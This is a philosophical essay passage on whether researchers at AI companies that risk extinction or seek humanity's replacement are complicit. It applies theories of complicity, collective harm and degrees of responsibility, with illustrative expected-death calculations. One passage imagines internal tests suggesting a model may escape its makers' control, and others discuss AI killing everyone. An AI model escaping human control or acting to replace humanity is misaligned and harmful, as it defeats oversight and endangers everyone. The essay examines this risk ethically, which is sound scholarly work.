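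A researcher at a risk-running AI company is in a similar position, since the leaders say they dread extinction too. That argument is no use in a replacement-accepting project, because a leader who expects AI to succeed us and thinks we should be proud of it already believes the work might lead to our replacement. Rotblat also had a reason to stay that he judged good enough until the news about Germany came. An employee of an avowed successionist does not have to wait for such news, because the leader's hopes for the technology may be on his website before she applies for the job.

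## What makes someone complicit in a project that others lead?

People often work hard for a project without sharing its leaders' aims. A researcher might develop training methods at a laboratory whose founder wants AI to replace humanity. She finds that aim appalling but stays because the problems are interesting and the pay is good, and the laboratory uses her method in its next model. Most people would say she bears some responsibility, but philosophers disagree about why. Some think a helper shares in a wrong by joining in with the people who commit it, while others think she does so by making a difference to what they do. Helpers usually do both, but in a large organization someone can join wholeheartedly without affecting the result, and someone who despises the project can contribute a great deal to it.

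### Joining in

The philosopher Christopher Kutz built his theory of complicity around the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of planes started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people, but any one crew could truthfully say that the city would have burned without them. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine's account of a talk by Kutz, sets out two common-sense assumptions about accountability. The first is that a person is accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and the second is that they are accountable only if they could have controlled whether it occurred. If both are true, perhaps none of the airmen is accountable for the firestorm.

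Kutz rejects both assumptions for things that people do together. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The crews firebombed Dresden together, as a collective act.
2. Each airman had a participatory intention, which means that he intended to do his part in what the group was doing.
3. We can ascribe a collective act to everyone who intentionally takes part in it.
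4. So if the act was wrong, each airman is accountable for it, however little his own bombs added.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is easier to accept for acts we admire. A violinist in the back row can say "we played the Ninth last night" even if nobody in the hall could have heard her, and we don't ask her to prove that the concert would have sounded worse without her. If she can share the credit without proving that she made a difference, it is hard to see why an airman should not share the blame in the same way.

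For Kutz, participatory intention establishes only that someone is accountable in some form. The form depends on who they were and who is blaming them. A survivor, a commanding officer and the airman himself may each fairly respond differently.

A participatory intention does not require enthusiasm. An airman who thought the raid pointless could still intend to do his part in it, and so can a researcher who dislikes her founder's philosophy. What she takes part in depends on what the group is doing. At a replacement-seeking company, the staff are building humanity's successor together, and a researcher who knows this and does her part has joined in building it. At a risk-running company, the staff together train a very capable model knowing that it might kill everyone, so on Kutz's view they are accountable for taking that risk, if it was wrong to take it.

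The usual objection is that this theory counts people as complicit even when they contribute nothing. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) discusses a New Zealand case in which a man named Larkin overheard people at a party planning to rob a liquor store. By his own account, he went along uninvited to stand watch, without telling the burglars. Then someone else shouted "Cops!" and he ran. The court found that he was not an accomplice because the burglary was over before he arrived. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been complicit, even though the burglary would have gone the same way without him.

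Kutz replies that the help must at least be of a kind that could have made a difference. A lookout could have given a timely warning, but shouting "shoot him!" at a deaf man could not have encouraged him to do anything. This rules out people who only hope that the project succeeds. The reply is good, but it concedes that causation matters to the theory after all, at least as a possibility. Standing watch counts and hoping does not because lookouts sometimes make burglaries succeed.

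### Making a difference

Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, argued in 1985 that complicity and causation are complementary ways of holding people responsible. According to Kutz, Kadish thought the law needs both because it presumes that people have free will. A man who lends his friend a gun does not cause the friend to shoot in the way a dropped match causes a fire, because the friend decides to shoot. The law therefore needs complicity to hold the lender responsible. Kadish still required that the help "could have contributed" to the crime, even if there is no reason to think it did.

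The legal philosopher John Gardner asked for more. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, holds that every accomplice actually contributes to the wrong, and does so through the principal, meaning the person who commits it. His argument goes like this:

1. Each of us answers directly for our own acts and not for other people's.
2. But some of our own acts consist in affecting what other people do.
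3. So we answer for other people's wrongs insofar as we contributed to them.
4. If what we did had no effect on anyone else's wrongdoing, there is nothing of theirs for us to answer for.

If I pay a hitman to kill my enemy, I cause the death, but only the hitman is the killer. Calling me the killer would treat him as if he were not a responsible person. Gardner thinks this is also why ordinary language has so many words, such as "torture" and "enslave", for things we cannot do by getting someone else to do them.

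His view is wider than Kutz's in one respect, because he thinks that failing to prevent someone else's wrong can also make a person an accomplice to it. It often doesn't, mainly because we are usually better placed to control our own conduct than other people's. A safety researcher who alone has seen a disastrous test result is an exception, because she is better placed than almost anyone to stop the release. If she says nothing, she may be complicit even though she never worked on the model.

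Gardner's view has difficulty with people who join a project wholeheartedly but whose work turns out to make no difference. Suppose two researchers join a company that aims to replace humanity, and both hope it succeeds. One invents a training method that the company uses. The other works just as hard on a method that fails its first test and is never looked at again. On Gardner's view, only the first researcher is complicit in what the company does, although the difference between them was luck.

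Gardner can reply that the unsuccessful researcher has still done wrong, because a failed attempt to help a wrongdoer is wrong in its own right, just as attempted murder is, but that we should not call it complicity. He can add that most help that looks superfluous does contribute. If a burglar breaks in with my crowbar, I have assisted that burglary, even if he owned a good crowbar himself. Help that contributes nothing is probably even rarer in research, where a failed experiment saves colleagues from repeating it and a gifted person's arrival encourages the others.

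That deals with most people who join a project that doesn't need them, but some help falls between contributing and failing. Kutz discusses an 1894 Alabama case in which a judge named Tally learned that his brothers-in-law were on their way to kill a man called Ross. Someone had telegraphed Ross a warning, and Tally wired the operator not to deliver it. The brothers-in-law killed Ross. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but the court held that it was enough for Tally to have "deprived him of a single chance of life".

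Kutz agrees that Tally was guilty, but denies that the court found causation. If the murder would have happened anyway, Tally removed a possibility of escape without causing the death. The court's standard seems to fit researchers who train models. Someone who brings a dangerous model three weeks sooner takes away three weeks in which others might have learned to control it. We may never know whether they would have succeeded, just as nobody knows whether Ross would have escaped.

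### Knowing help

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. This work summarizes their 2013 book of the same title. Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher, wrote the book partly because aid workers so often have to deal with murderers to reach the people they want to help.

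Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin think Kutz confuses contributing with participating. Georgia15's extracts from their book, *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, include their example of a Boy Scout collecting money for his troop. If I give him money, I contribute to the troop's project, but I don't join the Scouts. For complicity, they require only that a person contributes voluntarily and knows, or could and should have known, that the act contributes to something and that this thing is wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes matters worse but is not necessary for complicity.

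Crossing this threshold means only that a person must justify their contribution. They may be able to, and complicity may even be the right choice, as it can be for an aid agency that feeds refugees in a camp run by killers. Mellema (2016) uses the word differently in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, where an accomplice must perform a contributing action and is always blameworthy for performing it. The dispute is partly about what the word means, but Lepora and Goodin's usage is more helpful here because it lets us establish that a researcher contributes to a wrong before asking whether she was justified.

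They also distinguish accomplices from co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong itself. The pilots who firebombed Dresden were co-principals, because their flights together made up the firebombing. Researchers who train AI models may also be co-principals, depending on what the principal wrong is. If it is an AI later killing everyone, they contributed only indirectly, but if it is the gamble of training a model that might do so, they are co-principals because training the model is the gamble.

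Once somebody is complicit, the authors grade the blame by four factors, which georgia15 quotes from the book:

- **Badness:** how bad the principal wrong is. This concerns the wrong itself and not the wicked character of the person who commits it.
- **Responsibility:** how far the helper acted voluntarily and knew what they were doing.
- **Contribution:** how much the helper's act adds, or might add, to the wrong.
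- **Shared purpose:** how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants.

The most important part of contribution is centrality, which Lepora and Goodin define almost as a calculation. They consider all the ways the wrong might come about, weighted by probability. The larger the share of these that depend on an act, the more central the act is. If a company might reach a dangerous model by four routes, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and a researcher's method is indispensable only on the last two, the method's centrality is 0.3. A contribution also counts for more if few further choices stand between it and the wrong, if nobody can reverse it, and if the helper made the plan instead of just following it. Lepora and Goodin imagine one scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb and another who does a technical job on it purely for pay. Both are complicit, though their roles in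 planning it were very different.

The book presents blame as a function of the four factors. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes out the function as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

If responsibility is zero, blame is zero too, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless. A person can still be to blame without any shared purpose, because the first half of the formula does not depend on it.

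Suppose a company whose aim is to replace humanity employs a training researcher who rejects that aim and a cook who loves it. Let badness be 100, with responsibility and contribution ranging from 0 to 1 and shared purpose from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented. The researcher took the job freely and knows the company's aim, so her responsibility is 0.9. Her contribution is 0.05 and her shared purpose is 0. The cook is less sure that his lunches make any difference, so his responsibility is 0.5. His contribution is 0.0001, but he longs for machines to take over, so his shared purpose is 8.

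- Training researcher: (0.9 × 100 × 0.05) + (0.9 × 0) = 4.5
- Cook: (0.5 × 100 × 0.0001) + (0.5 × 8) = 4.005

The cook scores nearly as high on blame as the researcher, almost entirely because of his opinions. If we raise badness to a million, as we might for the end of humanity, and change nothing else, the researcher scores 45,000 and the cook scores 54. The formula doesn't specify how much wishing for harm should count relative to doing it, so we can get either result by choosing the scale. It is better to use the formula as a list of questions than to trust its totals. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, calls the framework "a bit clunky" but says it will help people think through their predicament, which seems about right.

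When a company risks causing human extinction but neither its leaders nor its staff want that outcome, shared purpose accounts for much less of the blame. Nearly all the blame then has to come from what people knew and how much they contributed.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians worked on this problem for centuries before philosophers did. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that a servant who knowingly helps his master climb through a window to rape a woman commits no mortal sin if he does it for fear of ill treatment or dismissal. The servant holds the ladder because he wants to keep his job, not because he wants the rape to happen.

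Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop, gave the theologians' distinction between formal and material cooperation its standard form. Formal cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's bad will, and it is always wrong. Material cooperation means helping with the act without sharing that will. It can be permissible if the helper's own action is not wrong in itself and there is a serious enough reason for it.

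The reason needed to justify helping with a wrong depends partly on how close the help is to the wrongful act. Proximate cooperation, such as holding a wrongdoer's ladder, needs a much stronger reason than remote cooperation, such as selling ladders. Theologians also consider how grave the harm is and whether it could happen without the helper. They generally condemn anyone who takes a direct part in the wrongful act, whatever they intend.

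Lepora and Goodin use largely the same considerations but treat complicity as a matter of degree, whereas the theologians hold that no benefit can justify formal cooperation. On the theologians' view, a researcher who joins a company because she shares its aim of replacing humanity cannot excuse herself by pointing to the medicines it might discover along the way. A colleague who finds the aim repugnant can offer that argument, though with human survival at stake the medicines would need to be remarkable.

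### Four jobs at the same company

The theories are easiest to compare when applied to a single frontier lab that puts human survival at risk. The table assumes that taking this risk is wrong and that nobody at the lab wants humanity to end.

| Job | Participatory intention | Actual contribution | Knowing contribution | Formal and material cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training researcher | Complicit | Complicit if her work affects the model | Complicit, perhaps a co-principal | Material and proximate, perhaps direct |
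| Safety researcher | Complicit if she sees her work as part of the same project | Complicit insofar as her work speeds up the model | Complicit to that extent, possibly with a good defense | Material, possibly with a serious reason |
| Chip engineer at a supplier | Probably not complicit | Complicit | Depends on what the engineer knew or should have known | Material and remote |
| Office cook | Arguable | Barely complicit, if at all | Barely complicit, if at all | Material and very remote |

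The theories differ least about the training researcher and most about the chip engineer. The engineer's processors may do more for the project than any one researcher does, so the engineer clearly contributes on a causal view. But the engineer sells to many customers without joining any of them. Kutz's main theory therefore applies poorly to suppliers, and he treats people who help a group from outside as a separate problem. This seems to be a weakness in participatory intention as a complete account of complicity. An engineer who knowingly designs chips for the project should count as complicit even if a different company pays their salary.

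The safety researcher, by contrast, may believe in the company's mission more sincerely than anyone else there, which on Kutz's view makes her a full participant. On a causal view, her sincerity doesn't matter, and her complicity depends on how much her work speeds up the release.

After 2001, American government lawyers wrote memos arguing that the laws against torture did not apply to the interrogation of suspected terrorists. The interrogations would probably have gone ahead without the memos, but Kutz thinks the lawyers were complicit because they gave the policy legal cover. When asked what they thought of it, they answered "good idea, boss" rather than "wait a minute." A safety researcher who signs a report saying that a model is ready for release is in a similar position. Unlike the lawyers, she may have been hired to say "wait a minute", and how complicit she is depends a great deal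 on whether she does.

On Kutz's theory, the cook's complicity depends on whether he sees making lunch as his part in building AI. He might, if the company serves excellent food to keep its researchers at their desks and he takes pride in that, but it would be strange for his complicity to depend on this. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, suggests a more promising approach, on which a person can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles that make up the organization. A cook's role would be much the same in a hospital, while a job training the successor to humanity makes sense only within a project that aims to produce one.

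### Rejecting the aim but doing the work

The theories divide most sharply over the researcher who despises the leaders' aim but does excellent work for them. Under American criminal law she would usually not be an accomplice, because most states require the helper to want the crime to succeed. On the theologians' view her cooperation is material, so she might be able to justify it. On Kutz's view she is complicit as long as she intends to do her part. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, widens Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough. Lepora and Goodin call her attitude "knowledge but not purpose" and consider her complicit, but less to blame than a colleague who shares the aim.

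Lepora and Goodin seem to be right about this. The company gets the same training method whatever she thinks of the founder, so her disapproval cannot cancel her contribution. But her attitude still matters, because it affects what she is likely to do next. Someone who rejects the aim can be expected to warn outsiders, refuse the worst tasks, or leave when her reason for staying no longer applies, as Rotblat did. If she does none of these things for years, her private opinion gradually comes to matter little.

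The law's reasons for requiring intention do not all apply to morality. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) imagines an employee, ill in bed, who gives the combination of his employer's safe to a man he knows is a career burglar and asks him to fetch some records. The employee doesn't want a burglary, but he knows there is a substantial risk of one and thinks the records are worth it. The burglar later goes back and steals the cash. Under the usual legal rule, the employee is not an accomplice because he never intended the theft.

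Kadish finds three reasons for that rule. It ensures that the helper is about as culpable as the person who commits the crime, it spares people from worrying about what others might do with their lawful help, and it reflects an ethic on which other people's acts are not our business. He argues that the law could punish some reckless helpers and still meet the first two concerns, so the real obstacle is the ethic, which he finds questionable. He does not recommend changing the law, because he distrusts how American criminal justice works in practice. That distrust gives us no reason to spare the employee moral criticism, which doesn't send anyone to prison. The employee risked someone else's money to save himself trouble, and a researcher who risks other people's lives to do interesting work has less excuse.

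### A wrong that may never happen

If AI never kills anyone, it seems odd to say that anybody was complicit in human extinction. On Gardner's view, saying so would be a mistake, because an accomplice is someone whose act results in another person committing the wrong. If nobody commits the wrong, people may have tried or been willing to help with it, but they were not accomplices.

Lepora and Goodin take the opposite view. They assess a contribution by what the person could and should have expected at the time, whether or not the wrong later occurs, because morality is supposed to guide us before we act, when we cannot know how things will turn out.

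Kutz reaches a similar conclusion by varying the case of Judge Tally. In one version, a break in the wire stops Tally's telegram, but the brothers-in-law kill Ross anyway. In the other, the telegram also fails, but Ross leaves town before they find him. Under the traditional common law, Tally is not guilty as an accomplice in either version. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential draft statute that several American states follow on this point, he is guilty of murder in the first version and attempted murder in the second. Kutz prefers the Code because Tally did the same thing each time and only his luck changed. This leaves open whether luck should also affect how much we blame him.

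Tally was trying to help with a murder, though, and his brothers-in-law were trying to commit one. A company that seeks to replace humanity is like the brothers-in-law, so a researcher who knowingly helps it is complicit in an attempt, even if the attempt fails. The comparison doesn't apply to a company that only risks extinction, because nobody there is attempting it. The principal wrong there must be taking the risk. A researcher whose work helped the company take that risk has contributed to something that has already happened, which meets even Gardner's requirement.

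On this answer, a researcher can be complicit only if the gamble is wrong. If the danger were tiny, or if the people exposed to it had accepted it for the sake of the benefits, there would be no principal wrong for even the company's most useful researcher to be complicit in.

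## Does one small contribution among thousands count?

A researcher may accept that her company is taking a wrongful gamble and still think her part is too small to matter. Thousands of other people work on the same models, and if she had taken the year off, hardly anyone outside her team would have noticed. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of thinking in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The mistakes are crediting each person with an equal share of the total, judging each act only by its own effects, ignoring small chances, ignoring small effects, and ignoring effects too small to notice.

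Parfit imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but by the end he is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their method. Each of them now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls these people the Harmless Torturers, and one of them could defend himself like this:

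1. My part makes no perceptible difference to anyone.
2. An act that makes no perceptible difference to anyone harms no one.
3. If an act harms no one, its effects cannot make it wrong.
4. So the effects of my part cannot make it wrong.

What happens to the victims plainly makes the torturers' actions wrong, so at least one of the first three premises must be false, and there is a case against each.

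Parfit rejects premise 2 because he thinks pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If it couldn't, each turn would leave the pain no worse than before, so a thousand turns would add nothing. But the victim is in agony. If imperceptible harms are real, each torturer does a tiny harm to a thousand people, which adds up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one.

Parfit offers a simpler case against premise 3. X and Y shoot me at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed me. Neither shot makes me worse off, given the other. If premise 3 were true, the effects of shooting me would not make either shot wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. I would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with my death, so Parfit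 counts only the acts of the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

These two replies can lead to different verdicts. Suppose only one torturer presses his button, once, and the victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. If imperceptible harms count, he acts just as wrongly as when all the torturers took part. If what matters is what the group does, he may not be acting wrongly, because there is no group. Parfit is inclined to condemn him but knows many people would not, so he prefers to rest his argument on what people do together. That argument is enough for frontier labs, where everyone knows they work with others.

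### A small chance of a great harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan finds it hard to take imperceptible pain seriously and attacks premise 1 instead. If we asked the victim after every turn of the switch whether he is in pain, he would say no at the start and yes after a thousand turns, so his answer must change at some turn. That turn makes a difference he can feel. A torturer who doesn't know which turn it will be can't be sure that his own is harmless.

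This reply works better for extinction than for pain, because extinction doesn't come in degrees. AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and one researcher's work either changes that outcome or has no effect on it. Her excuse then has to be that her work will almost certainly not change it.

Kagan's main example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 triggers an order, and 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. A customer who has no idea how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the harm, is one chicken's suffering. The size of the crate cancels out:

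expected harm = (1/n) × n units = 1 unit

If one contribution in a million triggers a harm of a million units, each contributor does one unit of expected harm, the same as if each had directly caused one unit.

Kagan adds that a customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If 67 people buy chickens today, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two for 66 customers as well. Even the fiftieth customer could have stayed at home without changing the order, because the next one would have become the fiftieth. Someone who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference, so the expected harm stays the same. But if I know for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, my purchase does no harm, and Kagan accepts that his argument gives me no reason to refrain.

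Mark Budolfson thinks that in real life we usually know something of this kind. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) describes a man named Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and his neighbor burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next time. On Kagan's reasoning, a customer should have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts. The chance is actually close to zero, because sales never get near 18,000. The 4,000 or more spare shirts act as a buffer. Budolfson argues that meat supply chains have buffers too, and that even small ones, if they are reliable, can push the chance of making a difference far below 1/n.

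Budolfson is right that 1/n is not a law. But a buffer makes contributions safer only while the total stays well away from the threshold. Suppose Richard's sales this month will end somewhere between 17,951 and 18,050, with every total equally likely. A customer has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering 5,000 shirts, so the expected effect of buying one is 50. He also quotes a related, older argument by Allan Gibbard. The effects of many people's acts, added one after another, equal the total effect, so if the total is a calamity, at least one of the acts must have done harm.

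Budolfson also notes that relying on buffers has the strange implication that factory farmers could make it harmless to buy their chickens by deliberately producing and wasting more of them. By the same reasoning, a company building a dangerous model could make it innocent for any researcher to work there by hiring twice as many as it needs. But extra hiring that doesn't make the project safer can hardly make working on it innocent.

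AI companies do have buffers. If a training run cannot start until a shipment of chips arrives in June, a researcher may change nothing by finishing her part two days early in May. But nobody knows how capable a model has to be before people lose control of it, or how far away that point is. Richard's customers can rely on years of sales figures. The researcher has no comparable record, because models keep getting more capable and no earlier model has reached that point. Budolfson allows that it may be reasonable to use the average effect when we know nothing else. The researcher knows a little more than that, but it's hard to see how she could be confident that the threshold is far away.

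Kagan imagines a light over the butcher's counter that flashes when the next sale will trigger an order. A researcher who has seen internal tests suggesting that the next model may be able to escape its makers' control is in something like the position of a customer who sees the light flash. She cannot say that her chance of making a difference is tiny just because the average contributor's is.

### Helping without making a difference

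Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks we should not rely entirely on the chance of making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, agrees with Budolfson that an act's chance of making a difference can be effectively zero. She also thinks that in some cases there is no chance at all, so she does not accept that every case must contain a threshold. But she holds that a person can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

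Andrea Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's account as two conditions. An act of a certain kind can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts:

- the outcome might fail to occur, at least partly because too few people act in that way; and
- the outcome might occur, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates this with passengers bailing water out of a sinking ship with buckets. If infallible pumps are going to start just in time to save the ship, the bailing is superfluous, even if the passengers finish the job before the pumps come on. If there are no pumps, whether the ship sinks may depend on how many people bail. Each passenger can then help, even if the ship would survive the loss of any one bucketful.

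In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) calls a case open if the outcome still depends on what people do and closed if it is already settled. The future of AI seems open. How soon anyone builds a dangerous model depends partly on how many capable people work on it, so a researcher who trains models can help to create a dangerous one even if no single week of her work is decisive. If catastrophe were already certain, she could no longer help to cause it in this sense, though Nefsky thinks there might be other reasons not to be involved.

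Nefsky asks why a useless act should count as doing one's part, a question that also bears on Kutz's view that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in. She imagines two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by puts in five dollars and another puts in ten, which buys three bars. A third adds a quarter. The machine still gives three bars, so the quarter adds to the money without helping the hikers. Similarly, an employee who writes reports that nobody will ever read may add to a project's work without helping the project.

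Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by the standards she applies to other people's theories. One is that a minor pleasure or convenience should not outweigh a moral reason. This seems to be a real difficulty, because an afternoon's work and a ten-year career can both meet the two conditions for whether a person can help. We still need some way to tell how much a contribution matters.

### When there are more than enough contributors

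An outcome is overdetermined when people make more contributions than it needs, so that removing any one of them would not change it. In the simplest example, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and by that test neither shooter caused the death.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. As *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains, Wright defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and was enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without the act. X's bullet, together with my standing in front of it, was enough to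 kill me. Without the bullet, that set is not enough, so X caused my death. The same goes for Y. Fumerton and Kress (2001) wrote that none of Wright's critics had undermined the central idea of his theory.

Suppose a company needs 600 researchers to build a dangerous model and employs 1,000, all equally useful. Any 600 of them form a sufficient set, and each person in that set is necessary to it. Under the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), each of the 1,000 is therefore a cause of the model, even though the company could have built it without that person. On this test, the excuse "they didn't need me" fails as a claim about causation. But the test gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't distinguish someone who was one of exactly 600 from someone who was one of 1,000.

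The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a scale. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular person's act. If the smallest such number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is:

degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, but if five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6 to 5 and hers would have been decisive. A winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make hers decisive. Here k is 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. In a 1,001 to 0 vote, k is 500 and each voter's degree of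 responsibility is 1/501.

At the company with 1,000 researchers, 400 others would have to drop out before the model depended on any particular person, so each person scores 1/401. In simple cases like these, the denominator is also the size of the smallest group, including that person, that could have prevented the outcome by acting differently. Here, 401 researchers could have stopped the model by refusing together.

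The scores are not shares of a total. The six voters in the close election have a combined score of 6, while the eleven in the landslide have a combined score of less than 2. Multiplying a researcher's score by the number of deaths therefore does not give the number of her victims.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what a person knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that is the responsibility each could expect to have. Similarly, suppose a researcher's company needs 600 people, and she thinks it equally likely that it has 600 or 1,000, including her. Her degree of blame is the average of 1 and 1/401, or about 0.5. So the possibility that she was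 surplus greatly reduces her blame only if she had good reason to believe it.

This kind of blame is narrower than culpability because the definitions leave out people's intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern point out that we would need to consider President Truman's alternatives before deciding whether he was wrong to drop the atomic bombs. The scores also depend on how we describe the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, says that people who accept the same definition may still disagree about which causal model fits the world. Treating researchers as interchangeable voters makes the arithmetic easy, but a company may have 900 people it could spare and three it could not.

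### Expected deaths from one person's work

The possible harm from AI is so large that even a tiny contribution to the risk can matter. Suppose that 8.3 billion people are alive, that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing them all, and that one researcher answers for a hundred-thousandth of that risk. Then:

8,300,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 8,300 expected deaths

These inputs are illustrative, and the result changes in proportion to them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has publicly put the risk above 10 percent, but many people think it is far lower, and nobody has measured a researcher's share.

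| Total risk of extinction | Researcher's share | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 830,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 8,300 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 83 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 830 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.083 |

If a researcher's share is 1 in 100,000, the total risk of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 83,000 for the expected deaths from her share to fall below one. If she thinks the risk might be at least that high, she cannot dismiss her part just because it is small. She might reply that chances this tiny aren't worth thinking about. In the example with 8,300 expected deaths, her share amounts to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Parfit considers a nuclear engineer who faces a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and thinks most of us would rightly expect the engineer to take it seriously. The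 researcher has the same chance of killing 8,300 times as many people.

She might also reply that AI could save a great many lives. It could, but if she takes a hundred-thousandth of the expected harm, she should take the same fraction of the expected good. Kagan shows that the fraction then does not affect the comparison, because if the total harm is greater than the total good, her share of the harm is greater than her share of the good. So the size of her share cannot settle whether the work is worth doing, although it does affect how the harm compares with her salary, all of which she keeps. Whether the benefits could justify imposing such a risk on people who never agreed to it is a further question.

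The weakest part of the calculation is the even division of the risk. Parfit calls this the Share-of-the-Total View and shows what is wrong with it using an example in which a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise the lift and save them. In the first version, four people are already going, and I can either join them or save ten other people by myself. If I join, my share is 20 lives, so joining looks better than saving the ten. But the miners would have lived without me, and the ten die because I joined. In the second version, only four of us can come, and all four are needed. My share is now 25 lives, so on this view I should go elsewhere if I could save 50 people there, even though the hundred miners would then die.

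What matters is how much my going changes the outcome, which is nothing in the first case and a hundred lives in the second. For the researcher, it is how much her work changes the probability of extinction. The estimate of 8,300 expected deaths is right only if her work raises that probability by one in a million. The change might be almost nothing if the company has plenty of people who can do what she does. If she solves a problem that had held everyone up, it might be one in ten thousand, or 830,000 expected deaths. A safety researcher may lower the probability, and a reduction of one in a million would save 8,300 lives in expectation.

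Individual contributions also don't have to add up to the whole. If removing any one of a project's hundred members would eliminate the 10 percent risk, each member adds 830 million expected deaths. It would be wrong to assign each of them a hundredth of that just to make the total come out right.

### Bringing a danger forward by days

For many training researchers, the most likely effect of their work is to make a dangerous capability arrive sooner. A company that does not reach that capability this month may well reach it later, so a better training method might bring it forward by only a few days. This estimate already allows for someone else finding the same method soon afterward. But the lost days could matter because, as in Judge Tally's case, they were a chance to prevent the deaths.

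How much the lost days matter depends on what people would have done with them. Suppose an extra year of safety research, better security and new laws would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, and each day of that year helps equally. Losing three days then raises the risk by about 0.008 percentage points, or roughly 680,000 expected deaths. If the extra year would help only a tenth as much, the figure is 68,000. Like the earlier inputs, these are illustrative.

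Both figures are much higher than 8,300 because three days is a lot for one person. If 100,000 people each brought the capability forward by three days, together they would bring it forward by more than 800 years. A more plausible total is, say, 20 years. The average contribution would then be about an hour and three quarters, which amounts to 16,600 expected deaths if an extra year cuts the risk by one percentage point. A researcher whose method really does save three days has contributed far more than the average, so judging herself by the average would be misleading.

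It is also possible that nobody would use the three days to reduce the risk. The researcher would then not make extinction any more likely, but if it happened, it would happen three days sooner. With a 10 percent risk, the expected loss is about 2.5 billion days of life, or nearly 7 million years. Three days is a small loss for each person, but ignoring small losses to very many people is one of Parfit's five mistakes.

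But if the technology turns out well, having it three days sooner could save people who would otherwise have died in those three days. Whether this benefit outweighs the risk depends on how likely a good outcome is, how much good it would do, and whether people are using the time before it to make it more likely. Three days saved in the laboratory may also make no difference if the company then has to wait for chips. A researcher can often find out by asking whether her work will make the next training run start earlier.

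## Is it an excuse that someone else would do the work?

A researcher who accepts that her work adds to a danger may still say that quitting would not reduce it, because the company would hire someone else. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considers a scientist who gives this excuse for taking a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that if he turns the job down, someone else will take it.

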